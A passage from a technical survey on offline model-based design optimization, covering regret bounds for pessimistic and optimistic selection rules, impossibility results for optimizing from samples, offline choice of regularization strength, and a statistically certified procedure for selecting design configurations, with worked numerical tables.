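The regret of a rule is the true value of the best option minus the expected true value of the option the rule picks. If n_min is the smallest number of measurements for any option, then for every α from −β to β the regret is at most

12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min)

No method can guarantee regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, so the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

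The hardest problems for every rule involve the option with the fewest measurements. If it has been measured n_min times, its value is uncertain by about 1/√n_min, so it could be slightly better or slightly worse than the others. A pessimistic rule rejects it when it is better, an optimistic rule chooses it when it is worse, and the resulting losses are similar in size.

We can learn little about real design problems from this equality. Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the bound is informative only when it falls below 1. Even with two options, that requires more than about 200 measurements of each, and in most design problems nearly all the candidates have never been measured.

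### Problems that favor pessimism or optimism

Suppose one option has 10,000 measurements and a true value of 0.6, while the other has four measurements. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and δ = 0.05, so β is about 2.7. The table gives each rule's regret for two possible true values of the second option.

| Rule | Second option is worth 0.2 | Second option is worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
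| Pessimistic | 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| Greedy | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic | 0.39 | 0.0001 |

A pessimistic rule almost always picks the well-measured option, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. An optimistic rule does the reverse. The four measurements may not help the engineer tell the cases apart, since an average of 0.6 is equally likely in both.

Xiao and colleagues derive a separate regret bound for each rule. Number the options from best to worst, let Δ_i be the amount by which option i falls short of the best, and let w_i = β/√n_i. Apart from a small added δ, each bound is the lowest value that the following expression takes for any option i:

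- pessimistic: Δ_i + 2w_i
- greedy: Δ_i + w_i + (largest w_j among the options worse than i)
- optimistic: Δ_i + 2 × (largest w_j among the options worse than i)

The pessimistic rule does well if the data include many measurements of at least one good option. The optimistic rule does well if the data include many measurements of every option worse than some good one, even if the good one was hardly measured. The greedy rule needs both conditions. For any option, the greedy rule's expression is the average of the other two rules' expressions, so its bound can never be lower than both of theirs. In the table, the greedy rule is also never the best, but the larger of its two regrets is only about a fifth of the larger regret of either other rule.

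Simulations with 100 options were consistent with the bounds. The LCB had the lowest regret when the data contained many measurements of the best or the tenth-best option and few of the rest. The UCB had the lowest regret when the data contained few measurements of the best option, or of the ten best, and many of the others.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best rule on every problem. They compare each rule only with rules that are close to optimal in the worst case, which excludes a rule that always picks the same option. The proof uses two problems with the same two options. The first option is better in one problem, and the second is better by the same amount in the other. On each problem, a rule biased toward the better option does very well. No single rule can match this performance on both problems, and the factor by which it falls short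 grows exponentially with √n_min.

That factor is a ratio between two very small regrets. With 100 measurements of each option, the options in the proof are worth 1 and 0, and the unbiased rule picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion tries. The table better shows how much regret the choice of rule can cause, because its differences are large in absolute terms.

### The case for pessimism

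Optimism needs more unusual data to succeed. Suppose m of the k options, chosen at random, have unlimited measurements and the rest have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic bound is then lower than the optimistic one with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

The subtracted term is the probability that the well-measured options are exactly the m worst. With two options, one of them well measured, this probability is 1/2, so neither rule has an advantage. With ten options, five of them well measured, it is 1/252. The same argument favors pessimism over the greedy rule. In simulations, the share of problems on which the LCB had the lowest regret of the three rules quickly approached 1 as k grew.

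The argument assumes that people choose which designs to measure without regard to quality. In practice, they tend to measure designs they expect to be good, which favors pessimism even more. Withholding the best designs, as Design-Bench does in most tasks, seems to be the one pattern that favors optimism, but an optimistic search could still easily pick a poor design, because random draws from the design space showed that the unmeasured designs in those tasks also include an enormous number of poor ones.

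The second argument for pessimism is based on regret relative to the difficulty of the problem. Xiao and colleagues measure difficulty by the error in estimating the best option's value when the engineer already knows which option is best. They then divide each rule's regret by this error. For the LCB, the ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of measurements. The ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit.

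In the first column of the table, the best option has 10,000 measurements, and its average is typically off by about 0.008. The optimistic rule's regret of 0.39 is nearly 50 times that error. In the second column, the best option has four measurements, and its average is typically off by 0.4. The pessimistic rule's regret is also 0.39, which is no larger than expected if this error is the measure of the problem's difficulty.

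This criterion is lenient in exactly the cases where pessimism does badly. Someone who cares as much about missing a great but rarely measured option as about choosing a bad one has no reason to adopt the criterion. Xiao and colleagues present their result as a description of when pessimism helps, which is when the data are good for predicting the best value.

Together, the two arguments make pessimism a more sensible default than optimism when there are many options and the data probably include some good ones. They do not show how strong the pessimism should be, and they apply only partly to design. In Xiao and colleagues' setting, measuring one option reveals nothing about the others, whereas a surrogate can use data from many designs to predict the value of an unmeasured one.

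### Objectives that data cannot optimize

On some problems, a surrogate can be accurate on average although the data contain no clue to the best design. The simplest example comes from Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*. A design either includes or omits each of n features, and the goal is to minimize its cost. A hidden group of √n features determines the cost of a design S:

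- 1/2 + |S|/(2n), if S lacks at least one hidden feature
- b/(2n), if S includes every hidden feature and b others

Here |S| is the number of features in the design. The best design includes exactly the hidden features and has a cost of 0.

Suppose n is 10,000, so there are 100 hidden features, and each measured design includes each feature independently with probability 1/2. The chance that a measured design includes the whole hidden group is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so in practice every measurement follows the first formula. A surrogate that uses this formula everywhere is right about almost every design drawn in the same way, but the data contain no information about which features are hidden. Any design the engineer chooses will almost certainly cost about 1/2 or more.

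The surrogate is still useful in this example. A typical measured design has a cost of about 0.75, and the surrogate correctly predicts that including fewer features lowers the cost. The design it predicts to be best has no features and a cost of 0.5, so the search improves on a typical measured design by about a third, even though it cannot reach the optimum.

Sampling larger designs could reveal the hidden features in this example, because some of those designs would include all of them. Balkanski and Singer prevent this with a more complicated cost function, in which masking features make the hidden ones indistinguishable from others in large designs. With that change, the result holds for data from any distribution, so no method can guarantee a cost much closer to the minimum than 1/2 from a number of samples polynomial in n. Yet a model can learn these functions to good average accuracy,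 and an algorithm that can query them finds the minimum efficiently. Without any data, an engineer could get within 1/2 of the minimum on average by flipping a coin between the design with no features and the design with all of them.

The same thing happens with coverage functions, which Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer studied first in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015). Each of n elements covers some items, each item has a weight, and the goal is to choose k elements that together cover as much weight as possible. One use is choosing which people to inform so that news spreads widely. An algorithm that can query the function achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum by adding the element that adds the most weight at each step. A model can also learn a coverage function to within any fixed percentage on nearly all sets drawn from the same distribution as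 the data.

However, no method can guarantee more than a fraction n^(−1/5+ε) of the maximum from a polynomial number of samples, for any constant ε above zero. If the number of items is itself polynomial in n, the limit is 2^(−Ω(√log n)), which shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. These limits apply regardless of computing time, and even if the engineer knows which items each element covers and lacks only the items' weights.

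In the proof, most elements are masking elements, and the rest form about n^(1/5) groups. The elements of one group cover mostly different items, so choosing all of them covers a lot of weight. In every other group the elements overlap heavily, so choosing more of them adds little. A small sample includes too few elements of any group to reveal the overlap, and in a large sample the masking elements already cover everything. The engineer may learn which elements belong together but not which group has little overlap, so has to guess.

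In *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove that the number of samples needed for a useful result on convex functions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even though the number needed to learn the functions in the proof to a given average accuracy grows only linearly. They also prove strong lower bounds for functions with a bounded rate of change and for strongly convex functions, which curve upward by at least a minimum amount everywhere. The failure has a similar cause. The minimum depends on a hidden division of the variables into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the critical part.

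Changing the level of caution cannot solve these problems, because the data don't contain the information any rule would need. But the theorems are about getting close to the optimum, and most engineers would be satisfied with a reliable improvement on their best measured design. The functions in the theorems are also built to hide their optimum, and more regular functions are much easier to optimize. Balkanski and colleagues estimate each element's contribution by subtracting the average value of the samples without it from the average value of those with it, then choose the k elements with the highest estimates. If the samples include each element independently, this method is nearly optimal for objectives that are sums of separate contributions.

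The guarantee weakens gradually as elements interact more. If other elements can reduce an element's contribution by at most a fraction c, the best possible guarantee is (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) of the maximum, which is 83% for c = 0.1 and 40% for c = 0.5.

### Distance between good designs and the data

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, try to relate the difficulty of a problem to distance. They argue that a surrogate only needs to rank designs correctly, because a search ignores the absolute level of the predictions. Their ranking error is the probability that the surrogate scores a randomly chosen near-optimal design no higher than a randomly chosen worse one. With high probability, this error is at most the sum of

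- the ranking error on the training data
- terms for the flexibility of the surrogate and the size of the dataset
- L × (the average distance from near-optimal designs to the data + C + the mismatch between the worse designs and their counterparts in the training data)

L limits how quickly the training loss can change with distance, and C depends on how spread out the data are.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that offline optimization is fundamentally unreliable when good designs lie far from the data. The theorem does not prove this, because it gives only an upper limit on the error. For example, if the true objective is linear, a linear surrogate with the right slope ranks every pair of designs correctly, however far they are from the data.

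The limit can also be very loose. The proof sets C equal to the largest distance between any two points in the data. In Superconductor, two materials are typically about 13 apart, so L × C exceeds 1 unless L is below about 0.08. Above that value the limit is uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1.

The paper's small experiment uses the Branin function, which has two variables and three equally high peaks. Lyu and colleagues trained surrogates on the worst 60% of a set of points and measured how often the surrogates misranked a top design against worse designs within a distance d of the data. The error rose with d, both for ordinary regression and for two methods trained to rank designs. However, they varied how far the worse designs could be from the data, while the theorem's main term is the distance to the near-optimal designs.

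The experiment also gives a reason for optimism, because how far a surrogate could usefully extrapolate depended partly on how it was trained. Lyu and colleagues' own method concentrates on ranking the best measured designs above the rest. Its surrogate recovered all three peaks even though its training data excluded the best 40% of points, while ordinary regression missed at least one. Errors were still more common farther from the training data.

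### Accuracy along the search path

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* proves that accuracy along the search path can be enough under a condition called algorithm-dependent learnability. For a method that compares predicted values, every prediction it uses must be within a fraction β of the true value (here β is an error, not the confidence multiplier above). For a gradient method, the surrogate's gradient must be within a distance ζ of the true gradient at every design where the method computes one.

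One theorem concerns the greedy algorithm that builds a set by adding the element with the highest predicted benefit at each step. The theorem applies to coverage functions and other objectives with diminishing returns. The table gives the fraction of the best possible value that the algorithm is guaranteed to reach.

| Error β | 10 elements chosen | 100 elements chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
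| 1% | 59% | 31% |

The same error does much less harm in a short search, because errors accumulate with every choice. The condition applies to every set the algorithm compares, including those it rejects. To choose 10 elements out of 1,000, the algorithm compares 9,955 sets.

A second theorem covers a local search that adds or removes one element at a time, for objectives that may fall as elements are added. With exact values, the search is guaranteed to reach about a third of the maximum. With 100 elements and an error of 1%, the guarantee drops to about 14%.

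These theorems do not overcome the impossibility results. On the hardest coverage problems, no method can produce a surrogate accurate enough along the greedy algorithm's path to guarantee a constant fraction of the maximum, because such a surrogate would contradict Balkanski and colleagues' proof.

For gradient descent on a convex function, or equivalently gradient ascent on an objective with a single rounded peak, the average of the designs visited in T steps falls short of the best design by at most

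(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

where D is the largest distance between two allowed designs and G is the largest slope of the true objective. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the surrogate's errors.

If the engineer confines the search to a ball of radius ρ around the starting design, D is at most 2ρ, and the bound compares the search's result with the best design in the ball. After many steps, the shortfall is at most about 2ρζ. A smaller ball lowers this bound directly and probably reduces ζ as well, because the search stays closer to the data, but it also excludes any better designs outside the ball. Taking more steps inside the ball does no harm, because the limit on distance provides the protection.

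Even weaker conditions are enough to improve on the starting design. A small enough step along the surrogate's gradient raises the true value whenever that gradient is longer than its error, because the step then points at least partly uphill on the true objective. The objective need not have a single peak. In the earlier example, where the true gain is 2r − r² and the surrogate predicts 2r, the surrogate's slope is 2 and the error in the slope is 2r. Each small step therefore raises the true value until r = 1, where the true gain peaks.

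So a restrained search can succeed even if the surrogate is wrong about most of the design space, including where the optimum is. But none of these results gives a value for ρ, the engineer cannot measure the gradient error away from the data, and the paper describes the link between its theorems and practical methods as motivational.

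## Choosing the strength of regularization without testing designs

Offline selection means choosing methods and settings, such as a penalty weight, a step count or a search radius, from the dataset alone. In Design-Bench, Trabucco and colleagues state it as a condition. Given the dataset D, the chosen settings H must be independent of the true score M:

P(H | D, M) = P(H | D)

In other words, if two different objectives could have produced the same dataset, the procedure must choose settings in the same way for both.

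An ordinary grid search violates the condition that no designs are tested, because it runs a method with every setting on a grid, scores the resulting designs with the oracle, and keeps the setting with the highest score. In the worked example, the penalty stops the search at r = 1/λ, and measured designs that lie close together could be consistent with either of two possible true objectives.

| Penalty weight λ | True gain if it equals 2r − r² | True gain if it equals 2r − r²/4 |
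|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | −8 | 4 |

The grid search picks the best λ for each column, although both columns have the same dataset. An offline rule has to pick one λ for both. If the two columns were the only possibilities, λ = 0.5 would be the safest choice, because it loses 1 relative to the best λ in either case.

Researchers can also violate the condition informally, by trying several settings on a benchmark and reporting the one that scored best. A setting carried over from other problems satisfies the condition because it was chosen without using true scores from the new problem, but how well it works depends on how similar the problems are.

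### Why the obvious criteria favor too little caution

The simplest criterion is the surrogate's prediction for the final design, but it always favors the weakest penalty. Let x₁ be the best design under a weak penalty λ₁, and x₂ the best under a stronger penalty λ₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be their squared distances from the start. Each design wins under its own penalty, so

f̂(x₁) − λ₁d₁ ≥ f̂(x₂) − λ₁d₂

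f̂(x₂) − λ₂d₂ ≥ f̂(x₁) − λ₂d₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ 0, so x₁ is at least as far away as x₂. The first line then implies that the prediction for x₁ is also at least as high. This holds for any surrogate, regardless of its accuracy, as long as the search finds the best penalized design.

The next candidate for choosing λ is the surrogate's error on measured designs that the engineer kept out of training. If the penalty acts only during the search, it doesn't change the surrogate, so the held-out error is the same for every λ. If the penalty acts during training, as in conservative objective models (COMs), the error is usually lowest with no penalty. In the one-variable surrogate from the discussion of COMs, a penalty that cuts the slope by a fraction q lowers R² by a fraction q². Held-out error measures accuracy where the data are, and conservatism usually reduces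 accuracy there to prevent errors elsewhere.

Accuracy can be a very poor guide even for choosing between surrogates, as Ma and Zhao's result on R² implies. For example, suppose 1,000 designs have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a surrogate predicts all of them exactly except the worst, for which it predicts 1.1. Its R² is above 0.98, but a search for the highest prediction returns the worst design. A surrogate that predicts 100 plus ten times the true value has a terrible R², but the same search always returns the best design. Ma and Zhao also show that when two surrogates have the same mean squared error, one can select the best candidate and the other the worst. They prove that the true value of a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best in every possible pool of candidates if and only if the surrogate never ranks two candidates in the wrong order when their true values differ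 by more than ε.

Ma and Zhao then measured how well a surrogate's accuracy predicts the quality of its choices. They fitted 432 surrogates on three tasks where they knew every candidate's true value. Two tasks involved tuning a machine learning model, and the third was a choice among 15,625 image-classifier architectures. Half of the surrogates were trained only on candidates from the worse half of the data, as in offline design. For each surrogate, Ma and Zhao calculated the regret of taking its top choice from 100 random candidates. R² predicted regret fairly well on the tuning tasks (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80) but poorly on the architectures (0.33 and 0.38).

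Screening more candidates can inflate the winner's prediction, as the selection tax implies, but in the experiments the effect depended on the surrogate. On the architecture task, linear surrogates overestimated their top choice by more than a set tolerance 95% of the time with 100 candidates and every time with 1,000. On one tuning task, the rate for random forests fell to zero as the number of candidates grew, probably because a forest averages measured values and so cannot predict above the highest of them. Two linear surrogates trained in the same way each overestimated about 25% of random candidates, but with 1,000 candidates to choose from, one always overestimated its top choice by more than the tolerance and the other never did.

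### As much conservatism as the fit allows

Trabucco and colleagues' rule for COMs is to make the surrogate as conservative as possible while it still performs well on held-out designs, accepting some loss of accuracy. They state the rule for both the penalty weight α and the threshold τ, but raising τ reduces conservatism, so for τ the rule makes sense only if it means "as low as possible".

The rule assumes that the fit starts to suffer at about the level of conservatism that suits the search, but there is no general reason why it should. The engineer also still has to choose how much loss of fit to accept, and this tolerance determines α. In the one-variable example, accepting a 1% loss of R² allows a 10% cut in the slope, while accepting a 25% loss allows a 50% cut.

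The Design-Bench results for COMs do not test the rule, because those experiments used the two default thresholds instead of a τ tuned to each dataset.

The benchmark's guidelines for other methods are mostly checks that a model hasn't failed. For a version of CbAS that retrains its surrogate as the search moves, Trabucco and colleagues suggest keeping the rank correlation on held-out designs above a threshold such as 0.9 and tracking the effective sample size. Such checks can reveal that a search has gone wrong, but passing them does not mean that the search stopped in the right place.

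### Holding out the best designs

A more demanding test is to hold out the best measured designs instead of a random sample. The engineer picks a threshold γ, trains on the designs that score at most γ, and checks the model on the rest. The model then has to extrapolate to better designs, as it will in the real search. After choosing the settings, the engineer can retrain on the whole dataset.

In the worked example, holding out the designs farthest from the best known design x₀ can distinguish the two objectives if the data extend far enough. Suppose the data reach r = 0.5 and the engineer trains only on designs within 0.25 of x₀. If the surrogate still predicts 2r, it predicts a gain of 1 at r = 0.5, where the measured gain is 0.75 for the first objective and 0.94 for the second. Assuming the overestimation is proportional to r², the engineer can calculate the ideal penalty weight, which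 is λ = 1 for the first objective and λ = 0.25 for the second.

That assumption may fail, since errors need not grow beyond the data as they did within it. The held-out designs may also not represent what the search will produce. They are real designs that turned out well, whereas a search tends to select designs that the surrogate overestimates. A surrogate could predict every held-out design correctly and still have a false peak elsewhere.

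Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, used this kind of split to find which metrics best predict a method's true performance. They trained many diffusion models, which generate designs for a requested value, with different settings on four continuous Design-Bench tasks, one of them a reduced version of Hopper. A separate validation model, trained on both the training and the held-out designs, predicted the values of the generated designs. Beckham and colleagues then correlated five metrics with the true average value of each diffusion model's top 128 designs. They made seven comparisons, four with one way of steering the diffusion model toward high values and three with another.

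| Metric | What it measures | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | squared difference between the requested value and the validation model's prediction | 3 |
| Fréchet distance | how much generated designs differ from held-out ones in the validation model's internal representation | 2 |
| Predicted reward | the validation model's average prediction for the 128 designs it ranks highest | 1 |
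| Denoising error | how well the diffusion model restores held-out designs after adding noise | 1 |
| Density and coverage | how much the generated and held-out designs overlap | 0 |

Agreement may have an advantage over predicted reward because it counts a prediction far above the requested value as an error, while predicted reward counts it as a success. Denoising error was the best metric only on the reduced Hopper task, where no metric worked well.

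The ranking is tentative because only one win separates first and second place, and it covers only diffusion models and continuous designs. The held-out designs came from the part of the data that Design-Bench withholds. For Ant and D'Kitty, the diffusion models trained on the worst 40% of designs and the validation set contained the other 60%, so the validation model had been trained on the best designs in the full dataset. An engineer has no such designs and would have to hold out some of the training data instead. Even with this help, selection did not always lead to good designs. On the reduced Hopper task, the chosen model scored 0.143, while the best training design scored 0.272.

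In the experiments, the guidance weight, which sets how strongly the requested value steers generation, had a very large effect on true value. Raising this weight acts like weakening the regularization.

### Scoring designs by their measured neighbors

Another option is to estimate a proposed design's value from the measured designs most like it. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, use this to tune a form of gradient ascent in which a learned policy sets a separate step size for each variable at every step. They had to choose the share of top measured designs for training the policy (10%, 20%, 30% or 40%) and the number of training epochs (50 to 400, in steps of 50), which gives 32 combinations. Their procedure uses only the dataset:

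- Train a network on 20,000 random sequences of measured designs, so that it places each design in a space useful for predicting value.
- Run the search with each combination and place the resulting designs in that space.
- Estimate the value of each result from its nearest measured neighbors, and keep the combination with the highest estimate.

The procedure relies on neighbors in the learned space having similar true values. Its main advantage is that an average of measured values cannot rise without limit, as a neural network's prediction can. But the average also cannot exceed the best measured value, and an improvement and a complete failure get the same estimate if they have the same neighbors. The procedure can therefore reject settings that lead toward mediocre designs, but it gives little guidance on how far to go beyond the best measured designs.

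With settings chosen this way, policy-guided search had the best average rank of 13 methods across six tasks. Training the policy on the selected share of top designs worked better than training it on the whole dataset in all four tasks where Chemingui and colleagues compared the two (0.949 against 0.890 on Ant, for example). Neither result shows how close the procedure came to the best of the 32 combinations. Chemingui and colleagues call the procedure promising but still describe the choice of settings as an open problem.

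### Adjusting the penalty during the search

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, reset the penalty weight repeatedly as the search proceeds. They train a second network, the source critic c, to give high scores to measured designs and low scores to designs from the search. The search then looks for the highest prediction among designs that satisfy

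(mean of c over the data) − c(x) ≤ 0

A design must therefore look at least as typical of the data as the average measured design does. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this limit into a penalty, and the search maximizes

f̂(x) − λ · [(mean of c over the data) − c(x)]

In theory, the right penalty strength λ is the one for which the highest achievable penalized score is lowest. Finding that score exactly would take too long, so the method draws random candidates and tries 200 values of λ. For each value, it picks the candidate where the gradient of the penalized score is closest to zero, as a guess at where the search would end. It discards values for which that gradient is too large, then chooses the remaining value with the lowest penalized score. The method repeats this for every batch of designs and retrains the critic every four batches.

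The published algorithm departs from the theory by multiplying each score by 1/(1 + λ) before comparing them, which can change which λ is selected. As a result, adding the same constant to every measured value could change the strength of the penalty, though it should make no difference to a design problem.

The procedure also replaces one choice with another, much as τ does in COMs. The level of caution now depends on requiring designs to look as typical as the average measured design, and nothing in the data shows that this cutoff leads to the best designs.

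Yao and colleagues combined the adaptive penalty with Bayesian optimization of the surrogate and compared it with 15 other methods on eight tasks. When each method submitted a single design, theirs had the best average rank, 3.8, followed by COMs at 5.5. On six tasks, its design beat the best measured design.

They also repeated the search with five fixed strengths, ranging from no penalty to a search guided by the critic alone. No fixed strength was best on every task. The adaptive version had an average rank of 1.9 among the six versions, and a fixed λ of 4 was close behind at 2.4. The fixed version scored higher on TF Bind 8 (0.654 against 0.570), although both varied widely between runs. On D'Kitty, both scored 0.71, well below the best measured design's 0.88. The main benefit of adapting the penalty may be protection against choosing a bad fixed strength, since the version with no penalty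 had an average rank of 4.5. Yao and colleagues note that the method needs a known distribution to draw its random candidates from, which not every design problem provides.

### Earlier work on offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning met the same problem earlier. They use records of past actions and rewards to choose a policy (a rule for picking actions). In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) objected that researchers usually chose settings by running each policy in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of working offline. They proposed training policies with different settings, estimating each policy's value from the data, and running only the k policies with the highest estimates. They measured success by the gap in value between the best policy in the whole set and the best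 of those k.

For each task, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies with three algorithms, only two of which kept policies close to the recorded behavior. The value estimates from training were too high for nearly every policy, and the third algorithm's were the most inflated. On simulated humanoid tasks, that algorithm seemed to produce the best policy when it had actually produced the worst. An engineer who compares penalty weights by the surrogate's predictions risks the same mistake.

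Paine and colleagues got much better estimates by fitting a new value model to each finished policy, a technique called fitted Q evaluation, and concluded that offline selection was feasible. The technique is less useful in design. Because there is only one decision to make, it amounts to training a second surrogate and using it to score the designs. The two surrogates may share errors, as members of an ensemble may.

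*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, which researchers tune online. The paper's alternative, TOReL, found settings with high true returns without online tuning, while a method that tuned by trial and error needed many real interactions to find good settings reliably. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews work that allows a limited number of real trials and uses a bandit algorithm to choose each policy to run based on earlier results. It also describes research on how an algorithm's apparent performance changes with the number of online evaluations used for tuning, a number that papers often leave out.

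*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) still uses the original workflow, applying it to policies that hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. The study ranks policies by the value estimates from training, the kind that Paine and colleagues found to be inflated. Even so, its first four policies kept buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained online did.

### What a few real tests would buy

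An engineer who can test a few designs doesn't have to rely on the dataset alone. In the worked example, one exact test at each of the five penalty weights identifies the best of them, whichever objective is true. Noisy tests may have to be repeated many times. If two settings lead to designs whose values differ by half the standard deviation of the noise, the engineer needs about 32 tests of each design before the difference is twice its standard error.

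Testing designs that the search selects is much more informative than testing designs drawn at random. Ma and Zhao recommend drawing a pool of candidates, letting the surrogate choose one, testing that candidate, and repeating. To be 95% confident that the surrogate seriously overestimates at most 1% of its choices from pools of 100, the engineer needs about 300 such tests with no serious overestimates. With random designs, the engineer would have to show that the surrogate seriously overestimates no more than one design in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests with no serious overestimates. For a looser limit of 10%, about 30 tests of selected designs are enough. For gradient ascent, the engineer could run the search from different starting designs and test the final ones.

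In Ma and Zhao's experiments, 120 tests of selected candidates were enough to set a lower bound on the true value of later selections. The bound was allowed to fail 20% of the time and failed at most 15% of the time. A bound based on 120 random candidates held for other random candidates but failed for up to 99% of selected ones. A related check, which compares the surrogate's choice with one fresh candidate, predicted regret much better than R² did. With 120 comparisons, its rank correlation with regret was 0.80 to 0.94.

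The results of such tests apply to one trained surrogate and may not hold for another with the same settings. Ma and Zhao used the same method and settings to train two surrogates to make deliberately low predictions. When choosing from pools of 100, one overestimated its top candidate by more than the tolerance 30% of the time, while the other performed well. A penalty strength that was safe for one surrogate may therefore need testing again after retraining.

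A small evaluation budget is not enough for strong guarantees about finding the best candidate. On a harder synthetic problem, Ma and Zhao needed 7,342 evaluations to certify that the surrogate's choice would be close to the best in its pool at least 90% of the time. Only 600 of these, on random candidates, were used to train the surrogate. When they trained on the candidates with the highest predictions instead, they needed 1,800.

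## Selecting settings with a statistical guarantee

Heuristic rules for offline selection may pick a good setting, but they don't assure the engineer that its designs will succeed. *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) describes a procedure that provides this assurance. It requires no new measurements, but the engineer has to know how likely each design was to appear in the data and how likely each method is to produce it.

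### The procedure

The engineer first lists the configurations to compare. A configuration is a design method together with its settings and its surrogate. The list, called a menu, might contain one method at 100 penalty weights, or several methods with a few settings each.

The engineer then defines success as θ ≥ θ₀, where θ is the average of some function g(y) over the true values y of a configuration's designs. If g(y) is 1 when y exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and θ₀ is 0.1, a configuration succeeds if at least a tenth of its designs have true values above the threshold.

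To estimate θ, Fannjiang and Park use prediction-powered inference, a technique that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It averages predictions over many unmeasured cases, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on a smaller number of measured ones:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ g(f̂(x̃ᵢ)) + (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ [g(yⱼ) − g(f̂(xⱼ))]

The first sum covers N designs x̃ᵢ from the configuration, and the second covers n measured designs that the engineer held out from the surrogate's training. The weight wⱼ is the density ratio q(xⱼ)/p(xⱼ), where q is the probability density of designs under the configuration and p is their density under the process that produced the held-out data. If a configuration produces some kind of design five times as often as it appears in the held-out data, errors on those designs get a weight of five.

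Next, the engineer calculates each configuration's p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the true θ were only θ₀. With K configurations and an allowed error rate of δ, the procedure selects those with a p-value of at most δ/K. This is the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. If no configuration passes, the procedure selects nothing.

### A small numerical case

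Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out proteins lack a certain mutation and 100 have it. A configuration produces half of its designs with the mutation, so the density ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 without it and 0.5/0.1 = 5 with it. The surrogate predicts that 2% of the designs without the mutation and 38% of those with it exceed the threshold. The predicted success rate across all designs is therefore 20%, twice the required 10%.

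In the held-out data, the surrogate correctly classifies every protein without the mutation. But of the 38 proteins with the mutation that it predicts to be above the threshold, only 10 actually are. The correction is 5 × (10 − 38)/1,000 = −0.14, which lowers the estimate from 20% to 6%. Without the weights, the correction would be only −0.028, and the configuration would still seem to succeed.

The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.6 percentage points if N is very large. A configuration tested alone with δ = 0.1 passes if its estimate is at least 1.3 standard errors above θ₀. This threshold rises to 3.1 standard errors on a menu of 101 configurations and about 3.4 on a menu of 249, so enlarging an already long menu raises it only slightly.

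### What the guarantee requires

With probability at least 1 − δ, every selected configuration meets the success criterion, so the engineer can choose any of them, such as the one with the most varied designs. The procedure may still fail to find a successful configuration when one exists, or may miss the best one.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The engineer knows the density ratios for every configuration. For the faster, large-sample version of the test, knowing them up to a constant factor is enough.
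- The held-out designs are independent draws from one distribution, and the engineer did not use them to train the surrogate.
- A given design has the same distribution of measured values in the held-out data as it would have if a configuration produced it.
- For a guarantee that holds with any amount of data, g(y) and the density ratios must have known limits. The large-sample version needs no such limits, but its guarantee is exact only as n and N grow.

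These conditions suit laboratory libraries, in which researchers mutate a protein at random with known probabilities. They suit old records less well, because people usually chose each design after seeing earlier results.

The density ratio must also be finite, so the held-out data must have had some chance of containing any design that a configuration can produce. Most Design-Bench tasks violate this condition because the benchmark removes high-value designs. The procedure can certify that a configuration makes rare good designs common, but not that it finds good designs the data could never have contained.

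### Why bolder configurations are harder to certify

As a configuration moves away from the data, its density ratios w become more extreme and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls. For n normally distributed data points in one variable, a configuration that shifts the distribution by m standard deviations without changing its width has an effective sample size of about n·e^(−m²).

In the earlier worked example, a design at position x relative to a reference design at zero has a true gain of 2x − x² and a predicted gain of 2x. Suppose the engineer holds out 5,000 exact measurements, whose positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and compares five configurations with δ = 0.1. The lower bound in the table is the true mean gain minus 2.05 standard errors, which is the bound the engineer would get if the estimated mean gain equaled the true one.

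| Shift (standard deviations) | Predicted mean gain | True mean gain | Effective sample size | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 3,894 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1,839 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 527 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 92 | 0.49 | −0.26 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 10 | 2.2 | −3.9 |

If success means a mean gain of at least 0.4, the procedure certifies the shifts of 1 and 1.5. A shift of 2 is best, but certifying it would take about 42,000 measurements. Choosing the configuration with the highest lower bound applies the LCB rule to configurations instead of designs, and here it selects a shift slightly smaller than the best one. Unlike the surrogate's predictions, the corrected estimates provide information about which shift is best.

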